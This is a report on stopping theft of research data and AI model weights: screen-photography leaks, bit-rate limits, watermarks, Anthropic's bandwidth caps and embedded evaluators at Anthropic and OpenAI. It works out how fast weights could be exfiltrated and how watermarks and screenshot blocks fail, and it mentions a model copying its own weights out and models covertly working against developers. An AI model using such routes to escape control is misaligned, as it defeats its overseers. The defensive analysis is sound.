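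TSMC reported the case to the authorities in July 2025, almost two years after the pictures in the meeting room. It had noticed irregularities during an internal investigation (Taipei Times, 2026). In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison, Wu to three and Ko to two. In July, Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected appeals by two of the former employees (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026).

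Chen needed only a modest number of pictures, but people can also photograph records in bulk. Fortune (2025) describes a legal complaint about TaskUs, a customer support contractor for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The complaint alleges that one support worker sometimes took 200 pictures of customer accounts a day, at $200 a picture, and had data on more than 10,000 customers on her phone. No court had ruled on these claims, but the pace is believable, since 200 pictures in an eight-hour day is about one every two and a half minutes.

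At that pace, it would take almost seven years to photograph the records of all 500,000 UK Biobank participants one at a time, or 50 days if the screen showed 50 people at once. A patient thief could therefore collect a large part of a simple table by hand.

Nobody could collect a large model's weights by photographing the screen by hand. If a screen can legibly show 2,000 weights, a model with a trillion weights would take 500 million pictures. A thief would have to automate both the display and the recording, and the speed of the picture stream would then limit how fast the weights could be copied.

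### An upper limit from the bit rate

The user's machine receives the remote picture as a stream of bits. A camera pointed at the monitor can't recover more information about the host's data than those bits contain. This gives a simple upper limit:

information leaving by the picture ≤ bit rate × session time

Microsoft recommends a connection of 5 megabits per second (Mbit/s) for a smooth remote desktop at 1080p, a common screen resolution, with 30 frames a second. Suppose the picture uses all of that:

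- A page of text takes up about 4 kilobytes, or 32,000 bits. At 5 million bits a second, it could leave in about 6 milliseconds.
- A table of 500,000 people with 100 two-byte fields each takes up 100 megabytes, or 800 million bits. It could leave in 160 seconds.
- The weights of a model with a trillion one-byte parameters take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. They would need 1.6 million seconds, which is 18.5 days of continuous streaming.

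The times change greatly with the bit rate. Microsoft's *Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP) bandwidth requirements* estimates that someone actively working in Word uses only 0.1 to 0.15 Mbit/s, because RDP sends just the parts of the screen that change. At the other extreme, uncompressed 1080p video needs three bytes for each of about 2 million pixels, 30 times a second, which comes to roughly 1,500 Mbit/s. (Microsoft's page gives 237 "Mbps" for this, but the sum works only in megabytes, with four bytes per pixel.)

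| What leaves | Size | At 0.1 Mbit/s | At 5 Mbit/s | Uncompressed 1080p at 30 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page of text | 4 kB | 0.3 seconds | 6 milliseconds | 0.02 milliseconds |
| Table of 500,000 people | 100 MB | 2.2 hours | 160 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 TB | 2.5 years | 18.5 days | 1.5 hours |

The last column applies if the host sends uncompressed video, or if the thief sits at a monitor plugged directly into the machine that holds the data. It does not apply to a recorder on the cable between a researcher's computer and monitor. That recorder would collect pixels at the uncompressed rate, but if the picture arrived over a 5 Mbit/s stream, the extra bits would add no information about the host's data.

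One terabyte is a reasonable size for a large model. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters and takes up about 1 terabyte. Many useful models are much smaller. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, would take about 31 hours to transfer at 5 Mbit/s. Rounding the weights to half a byte each would halve the time, usually with some loss of quality. An evaluator might also train a small model to imitate a larger one, which could take up 7 gigabytes and would transfer in about three hours.

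### How close a thief could get

These times are for the fastest possible theft. A real theft would be slower because the camera would misread part of the picture and ordinary desktop images use many bits for things other than the secret. An evaluator who streamed for eight hours a day would also need 56 working days, rather than 18.5 days, to copy the terabyte. Many evaluators have less time than that with a model before its release.

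The figures could make a host overconfident because the limit applies to the information in a file, which may be less than the file's size. A health table contains many repeated values, so a user could compress it before displaying it. If it shrank to a quarter of its size, the time needed to copy it through the screen would fall from 160 seconds to 40. Weights compress much less, unless the thief accepts a less accurate copy.

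The 5 Mbit/s figure is also only a recommendation. RDP has no fixed limit and can use all the available bandwidth, so a program that filled the screen with rapidly changing detail could push the rate well above 5 Mbit/s. The host has to enforce a limit itself. Microsoft explains how to do this for some types of RDP connection and uses 10 Mbit/s in its example. At that rate, stealing the terabyte would take about nine days. If the host lowered the limit to 1.5 Mbit/s, the rate Microsoft recommends for light work, the theft would take 62 days, but evaluators who look at detailed charts all day would probably find the connection slow.

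The limit also applies to each session separately. Four sessions at 5 Mbit/s could move the terabyte in less than five days, so the host has to add up the traffic from all of a user's sessions, and ideally from those of everyone working for the same organisation.

Published measurements suggest that cameras can fall well short of these limits. *Motion-Aware Optical Camera Communication with Event Cameras* (2024) reports 0.114 Mbit/s from a display to a specialised camera 1.25 metres away. In *A Systematic Scheme for Measuring the Performance of the Display-Camera Channel*, Chen and Mow (2015) found that results with phone cameras changed significantly when the setup shifted by 2 degrees and 3 centimetres. At 0.114 Mbit/s, the weights would take more than two years and the table about two hours. Neither figure is a maximum, and a recorder on the monitor cable would avoid most of a camera's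 errors.

Measuring how much picture data each user receives is a useful way to check for theft of weights. Someone who works on text for eight hours at Microsoft's estimated rate receives roughly 360 to 540 megabytes. Someone streaming at 5 Mbit/s around the clock receives 54 gigabytes a day, at least 100 times as much. A thief could stay within the ordinary range, but would then need at least 1,850 working days, more than seven years, to copy the terabyte.

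The same check is almost useless for the health table, because 100 megabytes is less than a third of one day's ordinary picture traffic. The screen is therefore a much weaker barrier for a TRE than for a company guarding a large model. A TRE has to rely more on choosing researchers, supervising them and keeping unnecessary personal details out of the data.

### Blocking screenshots

Microsoft's cloud desktops offer a screenshot block similar to Amazon DCV's. Microsoft's *Enable screen capture protection in Azure Virtual Desktop & Windows 365* describes two settings. One blocks screenshots and screen sharing on the user's own device. The other also blocks capture tools running inside the remote desktop, which could otherwise save an image on the server that the user could try to export later.

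Microsoft says the feature relies on standard operating system functions and does not protect content as strongly as film companies expect from digital rights management (DRM), the technology that restricts copying of films and music. On Macs, the block may not work fully with some programs, so Microsoft recommends Windows machines for highly sensitive material.

Screenshot blocking also depends on software running on the user's device. A user with full control of a personal laptop can interfere with that software in more ways than someone without administrator rights on a managed one. Screenshot blocking is therefore a poor replacement for a managed device, though it is a good addition to one.

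Microsoft's feature also requires users to install Microsoft's own program, and anyone who tries to connect from a web browser gets an error message. NHS England's SDE and the Data Safe Haven both rely on browser access, so researchers don't have to install anything. A host that wanted both the blocking and browser access would need a different product, or would have to accept weaker blocking.

Microsoft tells administrators to check that the feature works by starting a new session, taking a screenshot or sharing the screen in a video call, and confirming that the content is hidden. Like the Alan Turing Institute's clipboard test, this test covers only the ordinary command. Microsoft gives no failure rates.

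The feature would not have stopped the pictures at Ko's home. It mainly helps against malicious software on the user's machine and well-meaning researchers who take a screenshot for their notes.

### Watermarks

A watermark lets a host trace a leaked picture of the screen. Microsoft's *Watermarking in Azure Virtual Desktop* describes visible watermarks made of QR codes that appear across the remote desktop. Each code contains an identifier for the connection or the device, so an administrator can scan a code in the picture and look up the session. These identifiers are more precise than UK Biobank's participant numbers, which identified only the project.

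A visible code may also discourage people from photographing the screen, which is partly why Microsoft recommends it. This deterrent is probably most effective against careless users and people like Ko, who had a job to lose. A visitor who photographs someone else's screen has less reason to worry, because the code identifies the session's owner.

A user who can see a watermark can try to avoid it by cropping the picture, covering the code or photographing a part of the screen between codes. Hidden watermarks are meant to prevent this. The host makes small changes to the picture that people don't notice but software can later detect. The changes have to be faint enough not to disturb the researcher but strong enough to survive a photograph. Chen and Mow list several ways a camera distorts a picture of a screen, including dark bands, blur from a shaking hand, and moiré, the wavy pattern that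 appears when the camera's grid of sensors doesn't line up with the screen's pixels. Compression in the picture stream could also remove faint details before they reach the monitor.

Both kinds of watermark disappear if the thief copies out the information and discards the picture. Someone who photographs a table and types the numbers into a spreadsheet produces a file with no watermark. Automated theft of weights would also remove the watermark, because the thief would need only the numbers.

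Marks in the information itself can survive retyping. The canary trap, an old example, gives each person a slightly different version of a document, so a leaked sentence points to whoever received that version. UK Biobank's numbers work the same way. The host has to keep the differences from affecting the research, which is easy with identifiers but harder with medical measurements or model weights.

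Tracing also requires the host to obtain a copy of what leaked. UK Biobank could do so because the sellers advertised in public. Chen photographed TSMC's secrets for use inside another company, and the people who allegedly bought Coinbase's customer data wanted it to impersonate Coinbase staff. A buyer of model weights would also have good reason to keep them private. Watermarks are therefore more useful against leaks that people post publicly or offer for sale than against the buyers AI companies worry about most.

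### The shortest secrets

Some of an AI company's secrets are much smaller than its model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, examines how companies could protect what it calls algorithmic insights, meaning new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. An insight can be as large as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code or as small as a tuning trick that a researcher could explain in a few sentences.

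Size is a large part of what protects model weights, but it doesn't protect a few lines of code or a diagram, which fit in one photograph. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list "observable screens" among the channels through which insights can leak, and found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the attention mechanism, which underlies most current language models and is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

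A stolen insight can also be useful for longer than a stolen model, because someone who learns a better training method can apply it to each new model they build. They need computing power, data and skilled staff to do so, whereas someone with stolen weights can run the model immediately. The insight is therefore worth little to most criminals but potentially a great deal to a rival company or a state.

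This matters for evaluators because working with the weights can also expose insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can reveal some of the innovations used to create them. An evaluator who runs a model directly usually needs to know its structure, such as the number and size of its layers, and a description of that structure can fit on a single page. Even if a company limited outgoing data so strictly that stealing the weights would take years, one picture could still contain the whole description.

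The company can reduce the exposure by limiting what evaluators see. It can keep training code and internal documents out of their environment and, where a test allows it, offer tools that report results without displaying the model's structure. This is a form of compartmentalisation, or giving people only the information they need for their work, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat as the central principle for protecting insights. It also makes evaluators somewhat less able to notice things the company didn't expect them to look for.

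Passwords and encryption keys are smaller still. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes long, and a photograph of one could help an attacker reach far more than the screen displayed. Evaluators rarely need to see such keys, so the company should keep them off the desktop.

The RAND report sets out five levels of protection, each against a more capable attacker. Several of the measures concern screens:

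- Level 3, against criminal groups and insiders, includes controls on the clipboard and on screen capture, and measures to stop people from watching through windows.
- Level 4, against most operations by leading state-backed groups, bans outside devices from secure research areas. It also adds privacy filters on screens, checks on people leaving, and a rule that staff may work remotely only from approved fixed locations.
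- Level 5, against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, allows no remote work on the protected insights at all.

Under this scheme, a company that wanted level 5 protection for its most sensitive techniques could not let an evaluator view them through a remote desktop. At level 4, the evaluator's office would probably need to be an approved location without phones. The company could choose a lower level for a less important insight, since the report describes what each level would require and does not recommend one for everybody.

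The levels rest largely on the judgement of 20 experts, most of them in security, who disagreed about physical measures. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that the most advanced measures were necessary or worth the cost, while most of those from intelligence work thought them essential against states. There is some evidence that people can steal information by looking at screens. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, in which friendly hackers captured sensitive information by eye in 91 per cent of attempts, and within 15 minutes in about half of all attempts. However, the experiment tested company offices a decade ago, so it gives little idea of how easily someone could do the same in a guarded research area.

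### Reading rooms without phones

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, from the University of Oxford and the AI safety group Palisade Research, propose bringing outside auditors to the model instead, in secure reading rooms like those used for military and nuclear secrets. Visitors hand over their phones and other belongings at the door, guards control the entrance, and staff regularly search the room for hidden devices. Inside, the auditors can work freely with the weights.

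The proposal responds to the problem that some tests require the weights, but handing them over risks a leak. Volkov and colleagues cite two such leaks. A 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024, apparently through an employee of a firm that had received a copy, and Meta's LLaMA appeared on a public forum a week after its announcement.

These examples give little support to a ban on phones. In both, other organisations had received the model itself, so nobody needed to photograph anything. A remote desktop that kept the weights on the developer's servers would have removed that route without a special room. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that neither model leaked from an audit. Cases like TSMC's, where the secret was small enough to capture with a phone, are a better argument for a reading room.

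A milder proposal is a locked-down laptop that does little except identify the user and connect to the company's systems. It would have no working USB ports, printer connection or HDMI socket, so it would be similar to CASD's terminal but portable. Removing the HDMI socket would make it harder to record the screen through a cable. Someone could still record the screen with a phone, and because the laptop is portable, they could do so anywhere.

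Volkov and colleagues believe that rooms in universities and in cities with many AI companies could easily be worth the money, but they leave estimating the costs to later work. They don't know whether working in one would reduce an auditor's productivity by a fifth or a factor of ten, which matters a great deal when an evaluation lasts only a few weeks. Travel would take up some of that time, and evaluators would lose easy access to colleagues and their usual tools.

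A company could limit the inconvenience by using the room only for material that could be captured in a photograph of the screen. Evaluators could run most tests from their own offices, over a remote desktop with a capped bit rate, and come to the room to examine the model's structure or read internal documents. The company would have to classify its secrets by how much harm a single leaked page could do, as well as by how much the whole collection is worth.

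Even a well-run room can't stop people from remembering what they read. Someone who spends a day with a model could not memorise a useful fraction of its weights, but could easily remember a training trick that takes three sentences to explain. The company has to decide whether the evaluator needs to see secrets that short at all.

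## Anthropic's limits on data leaving the systems that hold its weights

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, limits how fast data can leave the systems where it keeps their weights. The limit applies to network traffic in general, so it could slow a thief who had already got past the login checks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents the limit as one of more than 100 new security controls introduced for Claude Opus 4, the first model the company released under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard.

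The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The other half of the ASL-3 standard covers misuse of a model through Anthropic's own products, mainly to get help with biological weapons. Anthropic adopted both halves as a precaution, before it had decided whether Claude Opus 4 needed them.

### Who counts as an insider

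"Most attackers" covers criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, politically motivated hackers, and state programmes that attack many targets with known techniques. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten other groups with similar resources that can exploit previously unknown flaws.

The standard also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines mainly by their access rather than their skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has access to the systems that process weights, even temporarily, or who can request it. An insider with no such access is a basic insider. An outside evaluator with a remote session on those systems would be a sophisticated insider, if Anthropic counts evaluators as insiders at all. The standard therefore does not cover the equivalent of a TRE's dishonest approved user.

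Until 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic widened the exclusion in the same month that it put the standard into effect, and called the change minor. The change seems fairly important for anyone planning to let outsiders work with weights, although several of Anthropic's controls would hinder insiders anyway.

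Claude models also run on cloud services belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent controls and names nine, including MFA, audit logs and approval for access, but not a limit on outgoing data. If a partner has no such limit, Anthropic's own limit would not slow a thief who copies the weights from the partner's machines. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, an online essay, disputes whether the company meets its standard. Part of the dispute concerns partners' employees who have physical access to the machines.

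### Getting access to the weights

An Anthropic employee who needs the weights has to touch a physical security key and write a justification, and then a second person has to approve the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic calls this two-party control. A thief who takes over one account still needs a colleague's approval, but the colleague sees a name and a written reason and may not know who sent the request.

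According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, only company-managed devices that Anthropic has explicitly approved can log in to systems containing weights, and employees' devices run only approved software. Users of privileged cloud accounts also have to log in again every hour, whereas NIST allows 12 hours between logins even at its highest level.

Anthropic's systems also reject operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even if the request carries valid credentials. An attacker who copied a session token, as attackers did with Citrix Bleed, would therefore have to use it from an approved network. A laptop farm might still get past this control if its laptops connect through the company's network.

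Anthropic also prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. It does not say whether the rule blocks every outside destination, which would stop modified copies too, or relies on recognising the weights. A rule that relies on recognition could miss a modified copy, failing in the same way as UK Biobank's non-downloadable mark.

### One terabyte a year

Anthropic does not publish the rate at which data can leave. In 2025 it called the controls preliminary and expected the limits to become low enough, over time, that an attacker would find it very difficult to copy the weights out before someone noticed. In February 2026 it described the limits more modestly, as making the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect.

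An example shows how strict such a limit might have to be. Suppose a company wants no more than 1 terabyte to leave in a year, which has about 31.5 million seconds:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 32,000 bytes a second

That is 32 kilobytes (kB) a second, or about 2.7 gigabytes a day. This rate is about a twentieth of the 5 Mbit/s that Microsoft recommends for a smooth remote desktop. A thief would need a year to copy a 1-terabyte model and three years to copy a 3-terabyte one, even if no other data left in that time. Copying a 7-gigabyte imitation of the model would take less than three days.

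The company would have to enforce the cap over short periods. If it checked only the yearly total, a thief with a connection of 1 gigabit a second could use up the whole allowance in a little over two hours. With a steady cap, the loss depends on how long the theft goes unnoticed:

data lost = permitted rate × time until detection

At 32 kB a second, a theft that went unnoticed for 30 days would yield about 82 gigabytes, or 8 per cent of a 1-terabyte model, which would usually be of little use without the rest. The cap therefore gives the company's monitoring staff more time, but somebody still has to notice the traffic and stop it. Anthropic writes that introducing the limits forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks. That benefit is plausible even if the cap is too high to stop a theft by itself.

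A company that sells access to its models can't apply such a low cap to all outgoing data, because its answers to customers have to leave too. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) notes that models are hard to isolate because they need to stay available online. Models produce text in tokens, which are pieces of words and are unrelated to session tokens. About four tokens make three English words, so 32 kB a second can carry roughly 7,000 tokens. That is enough for about 140 customers at once if each receives 50 tokens a second.

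The answers therefore need a separate route with a much higher limit, and a thief might try to disguise weights as answers. In its October 2026 update, Anthropic (2026) describes a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a particular set of weights. The company built it to detect tampering with its models, but in principle the same check could also detect disguised weights or other data sent by the route for answers.

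### Why the analysis has to stay inside

The cap conflicts most directly with research on how models work. Researchers often save a model's activations, the intermediate values it calculates while processing text. A model does its calculation in a series of steps called layers, and each layer produces a list of values for every token. Suppose a layer is 10,000 values wide and each value takes up two bytes:

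10,000 values × 2 bytes = 20 kB per token

20 kB × 1,000,000 tokens = 20 gigabytes

A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or around 4.5 megabytes of plain text. The activations from one layer for those tokens are more than 4,000 times larger. Under the 1-terabyte cap, exporting them would use up the entire company's allowance for a week. If the model had 100 layers of the same width, the activations from all of them would total 2 terabytes and take two years to export.

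The researcher can avoid this by running the analysis next to the model and exporting only the result. For example, an evaluator might look for a pattern in the activations that appears when the model gives an answer despite having evidence that the answer is false. A simple detector for that pattern needs one number for each of the layer's 10,000 values, so it is also 20 kB and could leave in less than a second. A sample of activations from 1,000 tokens is 20 MB and would take about ten minutes to export.

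This arrangement still has drawbacks for evaluators. They have to bring their tools into the company's environment, and they lose the underlying data when their access ends. Other researchers can't repeat the analysis unless the company also lets them in. An evaluator who finds something embarrassing to the company may therefore struggle to prove it to outsiders.

Raising the cap for evaluators would solve that problem but weaken the protection. Someone could copy out a one-terabyte model in fifty exports of 20 gigabytes. Activations and weights are both long lists of numbers, so a company that regularly approved such exports would have trouble telling whether one of them contained a fiftieth of the model.

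### The current policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, says that the company will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It refers to "a number of noteworthy security controls" whose details may change, but does not mention the bandwidth cap. In February, Anthropic said it had found the earlier policy's lists of required controls too rigid. The company could therefore replace the cap with something else it considered equally robust. If a published risk report describes a control, the policy requires Anthropic either to keep to that description or to report noteworthy changes.

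The policy as a whole also became less binding in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. The new versions separate what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

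Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by the company's own AI models. A cap on outgoing data would also slow a model that tried to copy its own weights elsewhere, and such a model might already have legitimate access to the systems involved. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) attributes changes throughout the report, including those to the appendix on weight security, mainly to AI's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks.

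Anthropic may eventually keep the weights on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside. In 2025 it described the bandwidth limits as a step in that direction. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) sets out a plan to simulate such a network on a very small scale, with "green lines" for limited remote connections. An outside evaluator working remotely would presumably need one of those lines. The first list of candidate projects also included a study of using protected hardware throughout research.

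In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run work in them to measure the effect on productivity, though it had not concentrated on physical security. It planned to start running models in isolated environments "in the near future". It gives no figures for how much productivity fell, which is what another developer would most want to know before trying the same.

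Outsiders cannot easily tell how common bandwidth limits are among AI developers. In 2025 Anthropic believed that its own limit was more unusual than its other controls, most of which followed established practice. A developer with a similar limit might prefer not to publicise it, and RAND accepts that companies have security information they cannot responsibly share.

### RAND's five levels and the EU's code

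*Securing AI Model Weights* introduced the five security levels that RAND later adapted for algorithmic insights. To develop them, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at leading AI companies. It sorted attackers into five groups by resources and ability, listed ways to steal weights, and looked for real cases of each. The experts then estimated which groups could carry out which attacks, and RAND drew up protective measures for each level.

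The list of attacks is reasonably well supported, because RAND generally required evidence that someone had used a method successfully. The estimates of who could carry them out are weaker, because they are rounded averages of expert opinion. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some disagreed significantly. The levels are useful as a common vocabulary, but they don't measure how often a company at a given level would lose its weights.

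RAND concentrated on weights partly because it thought they were easier to protect than a model's design or training data. One reason is their size. The other is that most people who use weights don't need to read them freely, so a company can give staff "copy-resistant interfaces", which let them run a model without being able to copy it. RAND includes limits on interfaces at level 3. In October 2024, Anthropic had a similar plan to give researchers tools "without direct access to model weights".

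ASL-3 and RAND's level 3 are on different scales. RAND's later report includes insiders at level 3, whereas ASL-3 excludes the insiders with the most access. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's level 4 once AI can automate the work of large research teams, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027, but it does not promise to reach that level itself. In February 2026 it acknowledged that defending against the most capable states would take more investment than it had made so far.

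The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, which is for developers of the most capable models, calls for MFA for people who can reach unreleased weights and for developers to harden the interfaces to those weights, for example by limiting the rate of output. A rate limit is narrower than Anthropic's cap, since it slows the data coming from a particular tool and may leave other routes open. METR (2025) has published a sample safety framework based mainly on the chapter, with placeholders for each developer to fill in.

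### Comparison with research-data controls

The table compares Anthropic's measures with those of the research-data hosts described earlier.

| Anthropic's measure | Counterpart for research data |
|---|---|
| Hardware security keys | MFA, although NHS England and UK Biobank use phone codes |
| Approved company devices only | Managed devices at Tier 3 of the Data Safe Haven, and CASD's terminals |
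| Approved software only on employees' devices | CASD's terminals, where researchers cannot add programs |
| Approved network locations only | IP allowlists |
| Separate network zones | A closed environment for each project in the Data Safe Haven |
| Tools that do not expose the weights | A partial one: the remote desktop sends only a picture, but programs inside it can read the records |
| Cap on outgoing bandwidth | A partial one: CASD limits the size and frequency of automatic exports |
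| Second person's approval for temporary access | None: hosts approve a researcher for a whole project |
| Decoys, such as fake weights, that reveal an intruder | None |

TREs could adopt two-party control, but it would be awkward for a researcher who opens the same dataset every day for three years. It suits weights better because most of Anthropic's employees rarely need to handle them directly. Evaluators who needed the weights throughout a project would be more like the researcher, and a colleague who had to approve their requests every morning might soon stop reading the justifications.

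The ten notable controls in Anthropic's February list do not include output checking, meaning a review of each outgoing file. The cap on transfer rate does not replace this review when the secret is short, because at 32 kB a second a one-page description of a model's structure would leave in about an eighth of a second.

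## METR at Anthropic: evaluators on company laptops

A cap on outgoing data does little to protect a secret that fits on one page. In 2026 Anthropic began showing many such secrets to outsiders. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), this access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

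The arrangement stems from a September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). He wanted them to verify that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models, and he compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

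### What the arrangement covers

EconoTimes mentions company equipment but not laptops specifically, although most office workers would get a laptop. It also does not say whether METR's staff can access model weights, whether they may work from home or what rules apply to their devices. Anthropic's published information about its own employees gives some idea of the likely terms.

METR's employee-like access probably doesn't include standing access to model weights, because most employees have to request access each time. METR's staff may be able to make the same requests, or Anthropic may have ruled this out. If they can, they are among the insiders Anthropic's security standard doesn't cover.

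The rules for employees' devices, which allow only approved software, probably apply to the evaluators' devices too. Evaluators could take a laptop home, but Anthropic's limits on network locations might then keep them out of sensitive systems. The office space suggests that Anthropic expects them to do at least some of the work on its premises.

### What METR used its access for

METR published its main findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had access for this work from 12 August to 29 October. METR therefore started two months before Anthropic announced the arrangement, and may have done some of the work before it received the company equipment.

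Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and time with researchers who could explain them. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR still got more access than it expected. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. The assessment therefore does not set a precedent for letting outsiders work with weights.

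Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were quite uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One of their main measures was a combined benchmark score, which had risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

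The access gave METR information that was not in Anthropic's public documents. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

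An evaluator could simply remember a figure like 1.97, so pixel-only streaming would have given this material almost no protection.

### Redaction as an output check

Anthropic relied mainly on checking what METR published. It could redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

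EconoTimes describes the redaction rights more narrowly, saying Anthropic can require redactions only within predefined categories of sensitive information. Anthropic decides what falls within those categories, so it controls the redactions in both accounts. The accounts may differ because older terms applied to an assessment that began in August, or the categories may be broad enough to cover most non-public information.

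Redaction resembles the output checks at a TRE, except that Anthropic had an interest in the findings, because it was reviewing an assessment of itself. NHS England's staff apply a published rule about small counts and have little reason to care whether a table makes anyone look good. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is credible, since a competitor would want details of how a company speeds up its research. But an outsider can't verify it, and according to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

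The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal report, without the new access. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but redacted nothing. METR's November assessment had better terms, but redactions removed most of its best evidence. A company has less to redact when reviewers see less, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of its openness.

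Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because the science of these risks is immature and outsiders need to be able to reach their own conclusions. Published evidence also lets people judge the evaluators, and makes it harder for a company to choose friendly ones. A tightly controlled desktop would not by itself give readers this evidence, because the company would still have to decide what to release, as TREs do.

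### OpenAI's on-site devices

OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "a secure, on-site environment" among its protocols. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides on site. OpenAI had to approve each of them first, and could screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

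The phrase "on-site devices" suggests that the machines stay in the building. This would make the arrangement closer to CASD's safe rooms than to a laptop an evaluator can carry around. Office staff nearby can see who is using a machine, which the company cannot tell just from managing the device. Transluce does not mention a ban on phones. For anything short enough to photograph, such a ban would matter more than the choice of computer.

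The table shows what each organisation will examine. It draws on Transluce's announcement and on OpenAI's descriptions of the other three, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved partway through training.

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems |
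| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, which Goodfire analyses with its own platform |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards successful attempts | Answers from checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and records of monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their written reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts |

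METR will sample from checkpoints, which means sending them prompts and reading the answers. OpenAI can run the model for this without letting anyone read the weights. Goodfire's work comes closest to needing the weights, because its researchers study the calculations inside the model. If Goodfire's software runs beside the model in OpenAI's environment, the activations it studies can stay there. Otherwise, OpenAI would have to allow very large exports of those activations.

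OpenAI gives outside researchers narrower access than Anthropic does. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable". It can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access".

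OpenAI also restricts how evaluators use and publish what they learn. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Apollo Research cannot use what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This rule covers spoken information, which a remote desktop cannot control.

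### How METR protects what it learns

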